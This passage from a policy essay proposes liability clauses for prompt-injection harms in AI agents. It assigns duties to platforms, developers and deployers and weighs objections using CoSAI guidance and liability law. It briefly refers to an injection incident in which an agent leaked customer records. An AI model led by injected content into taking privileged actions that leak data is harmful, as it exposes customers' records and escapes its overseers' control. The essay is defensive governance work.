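1. *The agent platform* must hold every privileged action that follows untrusted content until a fixed rule or a person has approved it. A model's judgement does not count as approval. The platform must switch this check on by default, apply it to every tool that the application developer has not exempted, and publish a list of the actions it cannot check.
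2. *The application developer* must keep a list of every route by which the agent can take a privileged action. Before release and after each change, it must test each route by replacing the model's output with a harmful request. It answers for any route that is missing from the list.
3. *The deploying organisation* must state in writing whose records the agent may open for each kind of task, and who may receive them. If it relaxes the platform's default, it must record who decided this and why, and it answers for any harm that the default would have prevented.

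The first clause only requires a result, so a platform could meet it with CaMeL's interpreter, a simple rule on email addresses, or a method not yet invented. One drawback is that platforms unable to track labels will hold more messages than necessary. Tool operators have no clause because, without a standard label, they wouldn't know what to send. Large customers can still require narrower credentials by contract.

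### Can everyone still disown it?

One objection is that a duty with several owners effectively has none. According to CoSAI, after an injection the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. People may also blame the AI system itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that the system can't pay for any share of fault they assign to it, so either the deployer or the user pays more, or the victim gets less.

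Naming one accountable party for each control, as CoSAI's own rule requires, solves most of the problem. After the newsletter theft, the developer can't blame the model, because the developer was responsible for covering every route whatever the model did. But some party must also answer for whatever the list of controls leaves out. Under the draft clauses, that party is the application developer, who connected the tools and can see which ones nobody has tested.

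Assigning the duty to a party also does little if that party faces no consequences for failing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party able to reduce a harm will do too little to reduce it if it has nothing to lose. It objects that the person who approves an agent's last step faces consequences today, while the designer of the faulty component behind that step does not. A support worker who clicks "yes" on the fortieth request of the morning is easy to blame, but the platform that designed the request needs something at stake too, such as a fine or a refund.

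The reply fails when every party has done its task and the records still leak, for example because the worker saw the true recipient and approved the email anyway. Under Varian's negligence rule, the customers then bear their own losses. Legislators who find that unacceptable can separate compensation from fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes two existing ways to do it. A court could treat the agent like an employee, whose employer pays for its wrongs, or like a product under strict liability, where the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. In either case, the customers could claim from the retailer without finding out which of seven parties was at fault. The retailer could then use the table to recover the money from any party that had neglected its task.
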